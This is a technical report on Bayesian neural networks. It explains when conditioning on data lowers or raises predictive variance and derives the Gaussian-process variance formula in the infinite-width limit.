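# Posterior and prior predictive variance in Bayesian neural networks: when data reduce uncertainty, and what that says about calibration

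## What are the prior and posterior predictive variances of a Bayesian neural network?

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. An ordinary network makes every prediction with the one setting of the weights found in training. A BNN combines the predictions of many settings, weighted by their probability, so its prediction at an input is a distribution. This distribution is wider where the predictions of the probable settings differ more. People use BNNs largely because they read this width as a measure of how uncertain the prediction is.

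Most of the theory concerns a network with one hidden layer. It takes an input $x$ made of $d$ numbers, computes $p$ hidden values from it, and adds those up:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j\,\phi(u_j^\top x)$$

Here $u_j$ contains the $d$ weights into hidden unit $j$, and $w_j$ is that unit's output weight. The function $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinearity, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The network has width $p$, and $\theta$ denotes all its weights.

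Two assumptions make this a BNN. The prior $p(\theta)$ describes the weights before any data come in; the usual choice is an independent Gaussian with mean zero for each weight. The likelihood describes how data arise: each label is the network's output plus Gaussian noise, $y_i=f(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Given a training set $D$ of $n$ such pairs, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

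$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

Weight settings that made the observed labels likely gain probability, and the others lose it. The prediction for a new label $y^*$ at an input $x^*$ is then an average over weight settings:

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution. Replacing $p(\theta\mid D)$ with the prior $p(\theta)$ gives the prior predictive distribution, the model's prediction at $x^*$ before it has any data. Either distribution can be simulated by repeatedly drawing a set of weights, running the network at $x^*$, and recording the output in a histogram. The prior predictive variance is the variance of the histogram when the weights are drawn from the prior, and the posterior predictive variance is its variance when they are drawn from the posterior.

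The simulation is easy for the prior but hard for the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) explain in *Position*, their case for sampling methods, that the obstacle is the denominator $p(D)$, an integral over every weight in the network that nobody can compute for a large BNN. Practitioners therefore either construct a random walk that visits weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability, or use optimisation to fit a simpler distribution to the posterior. Both methods introduce errors. In this report, the "exact" posterior is the distribution that Bayes' rule defines, whether or not anyone can compute it.

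### The prior variance and the width of the network

Neal (1994) pointed out in *Priors for Infinite Networks* that a prior on weights has no direct meaning and that what matters is the prior on functions it implies. The prior predictive variance is the simplest summary of that implied prior, and it depends heavily on how one scales the output weights.

The calculation is short, and Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, gives it in a slightly more general form with a bias term. Let each output weight have mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2$, independently of everything else. Then $f(x)$ has mean zero. Squaring the sum gives $p$ squared terms and many cross terms; the cross terms average to zero because the output weights are independent, and the squared terms are all alike. So

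$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(x)=p\,\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u^\top x)^2\big]$$

With $\sigma_w^2=1$ the variance grows in proportion to the width. If the hidden units have a mean square of 1, a network with 10,000 of them has a prior standard deviation of 100 at this input, which is far too large for labels that vary by about 1. Setting $\sigma_w^2=\omega^2/p$, for some constant $\omega^2$, cancels the factor $p$, so the variance no longer depends on the width. With a faster decrease, say $1/p^2$, the variance would go to zero as the width grows, and a wide network would put nearly all its prior probability on functions close to zero. Neal (2012), in the lecture course *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, draws functions from a network with one hidden unit and from one with a hundred, and cuts the standard deviation of the output weights from 4 to 0.4, a factor of $\sqrt{100}$,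 to keep the vertical scale the same. *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves, 2026) also uses the $1/p$ rule, because without it every extra hidden unit adds variance to the output.

According to *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), common practice departed from this rule by giving every parameter a Gaussian prior of variance 1 regardless of network size, which makes the variance of the function extremely large when the network is wide or deep. Depth matters because each additional layer can magnify or shrink the signal again. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (Noci, 2021) derives the full prior predictive distribution for ReLU networks of finite width and recommends choosing the weight variances based on both width and depth.

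This matters when comparing posterior variance with prior variance, because a large prior variance makes almost any posterior look like a great improvement. If the standard deviation falls from 100 under the prior to 1 under the posterior, the variance falls ten-thousandfold. But if the labels vary by about 1, the prediction may still be no better than guessing their average.

### Noise, and uncertainty about the function

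A new label $y^*$ is uncertain for two reasons: the weights are uncertain, and the label has noise on top. The law of total variance separates the two. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) states it as the average noise variance within each hypothesis plus the variance of the mean across hypotheses. For a BNN with constant Gaussian noise it reads

$$\mathrm{Var}(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\sigma^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x^*)\mid D\big)$$

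The same identity holds before training, with the prior variance of $f(x^*)$ in the last term. Only that term changes with the data. The network's output without noise, $f(x)$, is called the latent output. From here on, "variance" means the variance of the latent output unless noise is explicitly included.

Much of the literature labels the noise term "aleatoric" and the other term "epistemic". Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers have used each word for several incompatible quantities, and they prefer to ask how much of the uncertainty further data would remove. They also justify measuring uncertainty by variance when the loss is squared error. The best single guess is then the mean of the predictive distribution, and the expected loss of that guess under the same distribution is the variance. A different loss would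 call for a different measure. Variance also discards the shape of the distribution, so two narrow peaks far apart can have the same variance as one broad hump.

The quantity that compares before with after is the variance ratio,

$$r(x)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\mid D\big)}{\mathrm{Var}\,f(x)}$$

A ratio below 1 means the data reduced the uncertainty about $f$ at $x$. The ratio depends on the input, so the same trained network can have a ratio near 0 at one input and near 1 at another.

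### One weight and one observation

The smallest example is $y=wx+\varepsilon$, which has a single weight and no hidden layer. Let $w$ have prior variance 1 and the noise $\varepsilon$ have variance 1. At $x=1$ the latent output is $w$, so its variance before seeing any data is 1.

Now one observation arrives at $x=1$, with label $y$. The prior contributes $-w^2/2$ to the log of the posterior density, and the likelihood contributes $-(y-w)^2/2$. Completing the square gives

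$$-\frac{w^2}{2}-\frac{(y-w)^2}{2}=-\Big(w-\frac{y}{2}\Big)^2+\text{constant}$$

which is the log density of a Gaussian with mean $y/2$ and variance $1/2$. The estimate lies halfway between the prior mean of zero and the observed label, because prior and noise have equal variances. The variance of $f(1)$ has fallen from 1 to 0.5, a ratio of 0.5.

The same observation reduces the variance by a smaller proportion when noise is included. A fresh label at $x=1$ had variance $1+1=2$ before the observation and has $0.5+1=1.5$ after it, a ratio of 0.75. The general formulas give the same results. Williams gives the posterior variance of the latent output, which here is $1-1\cdot(1+1)^{-1}\cdot 1=0.5$, while Neal's lectures give the variance of the noisy response, $2-\tfrac12=1.5$. Anyone comparing published figures has to check whether they include noise, since noise moves every ratio towards 1.

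Mixing them up also gives intervals the wrong width. The central 95% interval for $f(1)$ extends 1.39 either side of the posterior mean, while the one for the next label extends 2.40 either side. If the first were used for the next label, it would contain only about 74% of the probability.

### Smaller, vanishing, calibrated

Three claims about posterior variance sound alike, and the one-weight model is enough to pull them apart.

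The weakest claim is that the posterior variance at some input is smaller than the prior variance there, so their ratio is below 1. It concerns one model, one dataset and one input. Fisher and Marzouk (2025) made a claim of this kind in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, where they reported smaller variance after training than before it in a ReLU network.

Contraction is stronger than reduction because it requires the posterior variance of $f(x)$ to go to zero as the amount of data grows. A single ratio of posterior to prior variance can't establish this, and a ratio that stayed at 0.5 however much data arrived would show reduction without contraction. The one-weight model does contract, since after $n$ observations at $x=1$ the variance of $f(1)$ is $1/(n+1)$. With noise included, the variance levels off at 1. Statisticians often require more than a vanishing variance.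 *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors* (Kong and Kim, 2024) uses posterior concentration, which requires most of the posterior probability to gather in ever smaller neighbourhoods of the true function. A posterior that narrowed around a wrong function would not meet this requirement, even though its variance would vanish.

*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) calls a regression forecast calibrated if outcomes fall below each predicted quantile as often as the forecast states, so that a 90% interval contains the outcome about 90% of the time. It treats sharpness, meaning how narrow the forecast is, as a separate goal and measures it by the variance. A forecast that gives the overall distribution of the labels for every input is perfectly calibrated but of little use.

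In the one-weight model, the posterior variance after one observation is 0.5 whatever the true weight is, but the reliability of the 95% interval depends heavily on that weight. If the true weight is drawn from the prior, the interval contains it 95% of the time. If the true weight is instead fixed at 3, three prior standard deviations from zero, the posterior mean $y/2$ averages 1.5 over repeated draws of the noise, and the interval contains 3 in only about 41% of them. The ratio of posterior to prior variance is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the interval is reliable.

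### More weights than data

A network is overparameterised if it has more trainable parameters than training points. Even a small network can easily meet this definition. The one-hidden-layer network above has $pd$ weights into the hidden layer and $p$ out of it, or $p(d+1)$ in total. With 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, it has 10,100 weights, so if there are 1,000 training points, it has about ten times as many weights as points.

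A model with two weights, $f(x)=w_1x+w_2x^2$, shows the effect. Both weights have prior variance 1, and we observe without noise that $f(1)=1$. Every pair of weights with $w_1+w_2=1$ fits this observation exactly, so the posterior variance at $x=1$ is zero. At $x=2$ these pairs give different predictions, and the variance falls from 20 to 2. At $x=-1$ the variance is 2 both before and after the observation, which gives no information about the function there.

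Large networks have the same freedom in many more directions. *Bayes without Underfitting* (2024) describes a subspace of weight settings that give identical predictions on the training data. When the labels have little noise, the true posterior concentrates around this subspace. Away from the training data, the predictions from these settings can differ. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) points to large valleys of weight settings that all fit the training data well but make meaningfully different predictions on test data. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that such disagreement is the best reason to average over weights, since picking one setting would hide it.

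Spare weights do not always produce disagreement, though. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, give the example of a linear network with one input, $M$ hidden units and one output. It has $2M$ weights, but all it can compute is a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the sum of $M$ products of weights. Fix the slope exactly and the prediction is certain everywhere. Each single weight nevertheless keeps a variance that approaches its prior variance as $M$ grows, because the other weights can compensate for whatever it does. One therefore cannot read predictive variance off the variances of the weights. (Kobialka and colleagues also use "overparametrized" in another sense, for a network with more hidden units than it needs to represent the process behind the data.)

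The overparameterised case is hard because the usual guarantee no longer applies. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under mild conditions, the posterior of a model with a fixed number of parameters approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate as the data grow. The prior stops mattering, and Bayesian intervals reach their stated coverage. Melev and Kauermann (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper sceptical of Bayesian uncertainty estimates, that the theorem has little or no application in modern machine learning, because the dataset is at best about as large as the number of parameters and usually far smaller. The prior then keeps a strong influence on the posterior, and there is no clear guidance on how to choose it. In the two-weight example, the variance of 2 at $x=-1$ came entirely from the prior. Had the prior variances been 100 instead of 1, the posterior variance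 there would have been 200, with the same data and the same perfect fit.

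## Must conditioning on data lower the predictive variance?

Conditioning on data does not have to lower the predictive variance. When the data come from the process the model assumes, the posterior predictive variance is on average no larger than the prior predictive variance, but it can still be larger for a particular dataset. This can happen in a neural network with uncertain hidden weights, although in some other models no dataset can raise the variance.

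### The average over datasets

Fix the training inputs and a test input $x^*$. Draw weights from the prior, then use them to generate noisy labels at the training inputs. This gives a dataset $D$ from the model's own prior predictive distribution, together with the value $f=f(x^*)$ that the same weights produce. Call the posterior predictive mean $m(D)=\mathbb{E}[f\mid D]$ and split the deviation of $f$ from its prior mean into two parts:

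$$f-\mathbb{E}f=\big(f-m(D)\big)+\big(m(D)-\mathbb{E}f\big)$$

Now square both sides and average. For any given $D$ the second bracket is a constant and the first averages to zero, so their product contributes nothing. What remains is

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid D)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid D]\big)$$

This is the law of total variance again, now conditioning on the dataset. The last term cannot be negative, so the posterior variance is on average at most the prior variance. The average fall equals the variance of the posterior mean, so data reduce the variance at $x^*$ on average only to the extent that different datasets would give different posterior means there. In the model with one weight and one observation, the label $y$ has variance 2 and the posterior mean is $y/2$, so the posterior mean has variance 0.5, which equals the fall in variance from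 1 to 0.5.

The identity also limits how often data can greatly raise the variance. The ratio of posterior to prior predictive variance is never negative and averages at most 1 over datasets that the model generates, so at most a tenth of those datasets can raise the variance tenfold or more.

But all these averages are over datasets that the model would produce. The prior may give very little probability to the process that produced the real labels. If so, the datasets that raise the variance may be rare under the model but common in practice. *Covariance-Informed Subspace* (Polette, Le Maître et al., 2026) derives the same identity for full covariance matrices and notes that outside the linear-Gaussian case the inequality holds only on average over observations.

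### Models in which every dataset lowers the variance

Suppose the prediction is linear in the weights, $f(x)=h(x)^\top w$, where $h(x)$ is a fixed list of features. The features themselves can be any function of $x$. Give $w$ a Gaussian prior with covariance $\Sigma$, let the noise be Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and stack the features of the $n$ training inputs as the rows of a matrix $H$. The posterior covariance of the weights is then

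$$\Sigma_D=\Big(\Sigma^{-1}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}H^\top H\Big)^{-1}$$

The labels do not appear in this formula, so the variance falls by the same amount for every set of labels, and that amount is the average fall. The formula also shows directly that the variance cannot rise, because the data add $H^\top H/\sigma^2$, a positive semidefinite matrix, to the inverse covariance. The fall can be zero, as it was at $x=-1$ in the model with two weights.

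Since the labels don't affect the variance, it falls even when they are extremely unlikely under the model. Polette and colleagues take a weight with a standard normal prior, multiply it by 0.05, add noise of variance 1 and suppose that the observed value is 30, about thirty standard deviations from the predicted mean of zero. The posterior mean moves to 1.5, but the posterior variance is 0.9975, slightly below the prior variance of 1, and gives no sign that the observation conflicts with the model.

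The noise does not have to be Gaussian. It is enough that the likelihood is log-concave in the weights, which means that its logarithm never curves upwards. Logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no labels, has this property. Let $J(\theta)$ be the negative log-likelihood. With a Gaussian prior centred at zero, the posterior density is proportional to $e^{-\psi(\theta)}$ with

$$\psi(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\theta+J(\theta)$$

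Saumard and Wellner (2014), in *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity*, use the name "strongly log-concave" for a density of this kind, a Gaussian multiplied by a log-concave function. The Brascamp–Lieb inequality limits its variance. In the form given by Wainwright (2025), in *Fast Score-Based Sampling via Log-Concave Reductions*, it applies to any differentiable function $g$ of the parameters:

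$$\mathrm{Var}\,g(\theta)\le\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla g(\theta)^\top\big(\nabla^2\psi(\theta)\big)^{-1}\nabla g(\theta)\big]$$

The matrix $\nabla^2\psi$ measures how sharply the log density curves. For a Gaussian it is the inverse covariance, so more curvature means less variance. Here it equals $\Sigma^{-1}+\nabla^2J$, which is at least $\Sigma^{-1}$ everywhere because $J$ is convex. If the prediction is linear, $g(\theta)=a^\top\theta$, its gradient is the constant vector $a$, and the right-hand side is at most $a^\top\Sigma a$, the prior variance of the prediction. Conditioning therefore cannot raise the variance, whatever the labels are. *Expectation Propagation in the large-data limit* (2015) states the last step as a matrix inequality, in which curvature of at least $B$ everywhere implies a covariance of at most $B^{-1}$.

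The argument holds only if the prediction is linear in the parameters. In the one-weight model, if the label is 6, the posterior of $w$ has mean 3 and variance 0.5, half the prior variance. But if the quantity of interest is $e^w$, its variance rises from 4.7 to about 431, because the data have moved the posterior to a region where the exponential is much steeper.

The argument also depends on the prior being Gaussian. With some other log-concave priors, multiplying by a log-concave likelihood can increase the variance. In *Optimal Covariance Inflation under Gaussian Tilts*, Gao, Ji and Liu (2026) start from a log-concave distribution over $m$ parameters with variance 1 in every direction. They multiply it by $e^{-t\|x\|^2}$, which is the likelihood of observing every parameter to be zero, with Gaussian noise. They show that the variance in some direction can then grow to the order of $m^{2/5}$,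 and prove that it can never exceed that order.

Their worst case is a uniform distribution on a convex body with one long axis. Points far out along the axis exist only where the other coordinates are unusually small, so at first they have little probability and the spread along the axis is modest. The Gaussian factor favours small coordinates, which reduces the spread in most directions but makes the far ends of the axis more probable, so the spread along the axis grows.

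This matters for at least one attempt to sample from neural networks. McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, study a one-hidden-layer network with fixed output weights and a uniform prior on the hidden weights. Their method introduces auxiliary variables, and conditional on these the distribution of the hidden weights is log-concave. They conjectured that its covariance is smaller than the prior covariance. They noted that this would follow easily from Brascamp–Lieb if the prior were Gaussian, but they could not prove it for the uniform prior. Their theorem requires a number of hidden weights proportional to $n^2$, which the conjecture would reduce to a number proportional to $n$ for a given noise level. The later result of Gao and colleagues doesn't refute the conjecture, because it concerns a different convex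 body, but it shows that log-concavity alone is not enough to prove it.

### Where a neural network fails the conditions

The likelihood of a network is generally not log-concave in the hidden weights. McDonald and Barron calculate why. In the notation used here, with the output weights $w_j$ held fixed, the curvature of $J$ when the hidden weights $u_j$ move in directions $v_j$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\Big(\sum_j w_j\phi'(u_j^\top x_i)\,v_j^\top x_i\Big)^2-\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\sum_j w_j\phi''(u_j^\top x_i)\,(v_j^\top x_i)^2\Big]$$

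The squared term is never negative. The other term contains the product of the residual $y_i-f(x_i)$, the output weights and the second derivative of the activation function, which can have either sign. Where this product is positive and large enough, the curvature of $J$ is negative. With a linear activation, $\phi''=0$, so this term vanishes and the network reduces to linear regression.

If the output weights are also uncertain, even a linear activation does not guarantee a log-concave posterior, because the network multiplies the weights of the two layers. The simplest example is $f(1)=wu$, with a standard normal prior on each weight and a positive label $y$. Near $w=u=0$, changing both weights by the same amount improves the fit, and the curvature of $J$ in that direction is $-y/\sigma^2$. The prior adds a curvature of 1, so the posterior is not log-concave when $y>\sigma^2$.

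If the hidden weights $U$ are fixed and only the output weights $w_j$ vary, the hidden values $\phi(u_j^\top x)$ are fixed features and the output is linear in the $w_j$. With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the linear guarantee then applies, so $\mathrm{Var}(f\mid U,D)\le\mathrm{Var}(f\mid U)$ for every dataset $D$.

The full posterior averages over $U$, and that is where the guarantee is lost. Applying the law of total variance inside the posterior gives

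$$\mathrm{Var}(f\mid D)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid U,D)\,\big|\,D\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid U,D]\,\big|\,D\big)$$

Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*, use expansions of this kind to find which level of a model accounts for the width of its prediction intervals. They stress that the total variance is fixed, but the size of each term depends on the order in which one conditions on the unknowns. The network's predictive variance can rise through either term. The data may shift probability towards hidden weights for which $\mathrm{Var}(f\mid U)$ was already large. Or the mean of $f$ may come to differ between plausible hidden weights, whereas before training it was the same for all of them because the output weights had mean zero.

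### Two outputs with a shared scale

Shifting probability towards a larger scale is enough to raise the variance, as an example with two outputs shows. Given $s$, let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s$. Both share the same unknown $s$, which is 1 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. Before any observation, each output has variance $0.9\times1+0.1\times100=10.9$. A network with two hidden units, each active at one of two inputs, and a common gain of $\sqrt{s}$ can produce these outputs.

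Suppose we observe $f_1$ without noise. Given $s$, this tells us nothing about $f_2$, so the observation affects $f_2$ only through what it implies about $s$. If $\pi$ is the posterior probability that $s=100$, the variance of $f_2$ is $1+99\pi$, and Bayes' rule gives $\pi$:

| Observed $f_1$ | Probability that $s=100$ | Variance of $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 2.2 |
| 2.157 | 10% | 10.9 |
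| 3 | 49% | 49 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 100 |

An observation of 0.5 is ordinary if $s=1$ but slightly unusual if $s=100$, so it lowers the variance of $f_2$ to about a fifth of its prior value. An observation of 10 is practically impossible if $s=1$, so it raises the variance about ninefold. An observation of 2.157 leaves the variance unchanged because the two Gaussians have equal density there.

The posterior variance of $f_2$, averaged over datasets drawn from the model, is exactly 10.9. By symmetry, the posterior mean of $f_2$ is zero whatever the value of $f_1$. The posterior mean therefore has zero variance, so by the law of total variance the average posterior variance equals the prior variance. Most observations lower the variance moderately, but about 11% raise it, many of them by a lot.

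That 11% holds only if $s$ is drawn from the prior. About 3% of observations raise the variance if the true scale is always 1, and about 83% do if it is always 100. In the second case, the rise corrects a variance of 10.9 that was far too small for outputs that vary by 10 or more. Networks that learn their output scale from the data can show the same behaviour, but a Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters cannot, because its posterior variance does not depend on the labels.

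### Nonlinear models and yes-or-no outcomes

With a Gaussian prior, there is an exact test for whether a given dataset lowers the variance. Polette and colleagues obtain it by integrating by parts twice. For a single parameter with prior variance $c$, their formula reads

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid D)=c+c^2\Big(\mathrm{Var}\big(J'(\theta)\mid D\big)-\mathbb{E}\big[J''(\theta)\mid D\big]\Big)$$

The variance falls when the posterior mean of the negative log-likelihood's curvature exceeds the posterior variance of its slope. In the one-weight model, the curvature is 1 and the slope $w-y$ has posterior variance 0.5, so the variance falls from 1 to $1+0.5-1=0.5$, as before. The test is hard to use in advance because both terms depend on the posterior.

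They also give two examples that fail it. In one, a parameter $\theta$ has a standard normal prior, the observation is $\theta^2$ plus noise of variance 10, and the observed value is 10. Since $\theta$ and $-\theta$ explain this equally well, the posterior has two peaks, at about $\pm2.2$. Numerical integration gives a posterior variance of about 4.15, up from 1 under the prior.

In this example, the observation makes the output more uncertain as well as the weight. The variance of $\theta^2$ rises from 2 under the prior to about 8.5 under the posterior. It rises because the prior put most of its probability on values of $\theta^2$ near zero, and the observation moved the distribution to larger values without determining them precisely. Greater uncertainty about $\theta$ would not guarantee this increase, because the sign of $\theta$ does not affect the prediction.

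In the other example, the posterior has a single peak. The observation is $\theta^3$ plus noise of variance 2,000, and the observed value is 200. Matching it exactly would take $\theta\approx5.8$, which is very implausible under the standard normal prior, but the noise is large enough for values near zero to remain possible. The posterior stays mostly near zero, with a long tail towards 5.8, and the variance rises from 1 to about 1.73. An observation of 200 is about 4.5 standard deviations from the model's prior predictive mean, so the model would hardly ever generate such a dataset. Polette and colleagues say that a rise in variance is uncommon under a Gaussian prior and happens more often under priors of other shapes.

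These cases matter in practice because their method saves computation by searching for directions in parameter space in which the posterior variance is small relative to the prior variance, and it leaves the prior in place in the other directions. In a test with 200 unknown gas concentrations and 70,800 simulated measurements, it kept only 30 directions, all with a variance ratio of at most 0.6. The method would also leave the prior in place in a direction where the data raised the variance, or moved the mean without changing the variance, even though the data were highly informative about that direction.

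For yes-or-no outcomes a single surprising observation can be enough. Let $q$ be an unknown probability of success, and describe the belief about it by a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. The updating rule, which Chaudhuri and colleagues use in one of their examples, adds each success to the first parameter and each failure to the second. A Beta$(a,b)$ distribution has mean $a/(a+b)$ and variance

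$$\frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)}$$

A Beta(9,1) prior has mean 0.9 and variance 0.0082. One failure changes it to Beta(9,2), with mean 0.82 and variance 0.0124, a rise of about 50%. The variance then falls below its starting value only after three successes in a row. One success instead of the failure would have given Beta(10,1), with variance 0.0069. A success has prior probability 0.9, so the average posterior variance is $0.9\times0.0069+0.1\times0.0124=0.0074$, which is below the prior variance, as the law of total variance requires.

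The Beta(9,1) density is proportional to $q^8$ and the likelihood of a failure is $1-q$. Both are log-concave, and the prediction $q$ is linear in the parameter, so this example meets every condition for Brascamp–Lieb except the Gaussian prior. The high-dimensional construction of Gao and colleagues is therefore needed only to show how large a rise in variance can be, not to produce one.

### The same result for entropy

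Variance is not the only measure of spread. Entropy, the average of minus the log probability, is the usual alternative, and it behaves in much the same way. Write $\mathcal{H}(f)$ for the entropy of the prior predictive distribution and $\mathcal{H}(f\mid D)$ for the entropy of the posterior predictive distribution after one particular dataset. Then

$$\mathcal{H}(f)-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{H}(f\mid D)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(f\mid D)\,\|\,p(f)\big)\Big]\ge0$$

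The right-hand side is the mutual information between $f$ and the data. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative, so the entropy falls on average over datasets drawn from the model. For a single dataset, the change in entropy does not equal the divergence and can have either sign. In the Beta example, the entropy of the next outcome starts at 0.469 bits. A success lowers it to 0.439 and a failure raises it to 0.684, for an average of 0.464 when weighted by the probability of each outcome.

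Variance and entropy can disagree about whether data reduce uncertainty on average. In the example with a shared scale, observing $f_1$ leaves the average variance of $f_2$ unchanged but reduces its average entropy, because the two outputs are dependent and so have positive mutual information. Both measures increase after the surprising observation $f_1=10$. This observation removes nearly all doubt about $s$, but it does so by showing that the scale is large, so the entropy of $f_2$ rises from less than 2.0 to 3.7 nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

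## How far does the variance fall in an infinitely wide network?

In the limit of infinite width, with the dataset held fixed, the data can never raise a Bayesian neural network's predictive variance, and an exact formula gives the reduction at every input. The same guarantee holds for models that are linear in their weights, but not for networks of finite width.

### The prior becomes a Gaussian process

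Give each output weight variance $\omega^2/p$, as before. At a fixed input, $f(x)$ is then a sum of $p$ independent terms with the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a Gaussian as the width $p$ grows. The same argument works for several inputs together, which means that the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. Two things determine it completely: its mean function, which is zero here, and its kernel, the covariance between the outputs at two inputs:

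$$k(x,x')=\omega^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u^\top x)\,\phi(u^\top x')\big]$$

Neal found this limit for one hidden layer in 1994. Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves prove convergence for independent weights, not necessarily Gaussian, with mean zero and finite variance, provided the output variance is also finite. In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017), Lee, Bahri and colleagues extended the result to deep networks by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another, and named the limit the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). Each layer's kernel follows from the previous layer's kernel by treating the previous layer's values at two inputs as correlated Gaussians, applying $\phi$ to both, and averaging the product.

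Widening the network changes the shape of the prior distribution of $f(x)$ but not its variance, which the $1/p$ rule holds constant. Given the hidden weights $U$, $f(x)$ is Gaussian with variance $\frac{\omega^2}{p}\sum_j\phi(u_j^\top x)^2$, which varies between draws of $U$. For ReLU units with Gaussian weights, the standard deviation of this conditional variance is about 71% of its mean with 10 hidden units and about 7% with 1,000. In the infinite-width limit the conditional variance is constant, so the data cannot shift the posterior toward hidden weights that give a higher variance. All typical settings of the hidden weights also lead to the same posterior mean. The limit therefore removes both ways in which data could raise the variance in a network of finite width.

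The width needed to guarantee nearly Gaussian outputs depends on the number of inputs. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) bounds the distance between the network's outputs at $n$ inputs and their Gaussian limit. For polynomial activations and width $p$, the bound is of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, so the width must grow at least as fast as $n$ for the bound to be informative. The bound on the root-mean-square error per input is of order $1/\sqrt{p}$, whatever $n$ is. These are upper bounds on the error in the prior, so a narrower network may still be close to Gaussian.

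### The exact posterior converges too

Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that, with the data fixed, the exact posterior over functions converges to the posterior under the Gaussian process prior as the network gets wider. The Gaussian limit of the prior is therefore useful for studying the posterior too.

The proof is short. Write $\ell(f)$ for the likelihood of the observed labels. The posterior average of any quantity $h(f)$ is a ratio of two prior averages:

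$$\mathbb{E}[h(f)\mid D]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h(f)\,\ell(f)]}{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f)]}$$

Hron and colleagues assume that the labels depend on the weights only through the network's outputs at the training inputs, and that $\ell$ is bounded, continuous and the same at every width. Gaussian noise of fixed variance satisfies these assumptions. If $h$ is also bounded and continuous, both prior averages converge because the prior converges, and their ratio does too.

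Proving that the variance converges takes one more step, because the squared output is unbounded. Hron and colleagues show that posterior averages of an unbounded quantity still converge if its average size under the prior converges. With one hidden layer and the $1/p$ rule, the prior average of $f(x)^2$ is the same at every width, so the posterior variance converges.

They also checked the result by simulation on a small dataset. They drew weights from the prior and accepted each draw with a probability proportional to its likelihood, which produces exact samples from the posterior. The networks had three hidden layers, and the noise variance was 0.01. Out of two million draws, they accepted 3,187 at width 1 and 8,596 at width 1,000. As the width increased, the posterior mean and covariance approached those of the Gaussian process. The acceptance rate was below half a percent even on this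 small dataset, so the method cannot test the theorem on a large one.

No single weight has to change much for this to happen. Hron and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the posterior of any fixed weight (other than an output bias) equals its prior. They give the example of a linear regression with $p$ weights, each with prior variance $1/p$, where the distance between the prior and the posterior of the weights shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{n/p}$. The data shift many weights by tiny amounts, which together change the function.

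The results above are for the exact posterior. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026) show in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* that, for linear networks, mean-field variational inference can instead return to the prior as the width grows.

### The formula for the variance

Let $X$ stand for the $n$ training inputs, $K$ for the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between them, and $k(x,X)$ for the row of kernel values between $x$ and each training input. Under the NNGP posterior with Gaussian noise,

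$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\mid D\big)=k(x,x)-k(x,X)\,(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\,k(X,x)$$

Before training, $f(x)$ and the vector of labels $y$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and the formula follows from this. We can write $f(x)$ as a weighted sum of the labels, $c^\top y$, plus a remainder, and choose $c$ so that the remainder is uncorrelated with every label. This requires $(K+\sigma^2I)\,c=k(X,x)$. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are independent, so learning the labels doesn't change the distribution of the remainder. Once the labels are known, $c^\top y$ is a constant, equal to the posterior mean, and the posterior variance of $f(x)$ is the variance of the remainder, which is the right-hand side of the formula.

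The first term is the prior variance. The matrix $K+\sigma^2I$ is positive definite, so the subtracted term is never negative and the variance ratio never exceeds 1. The ratio equals 1 only if the output at $x$ is uncorrelated with the output at every training input.

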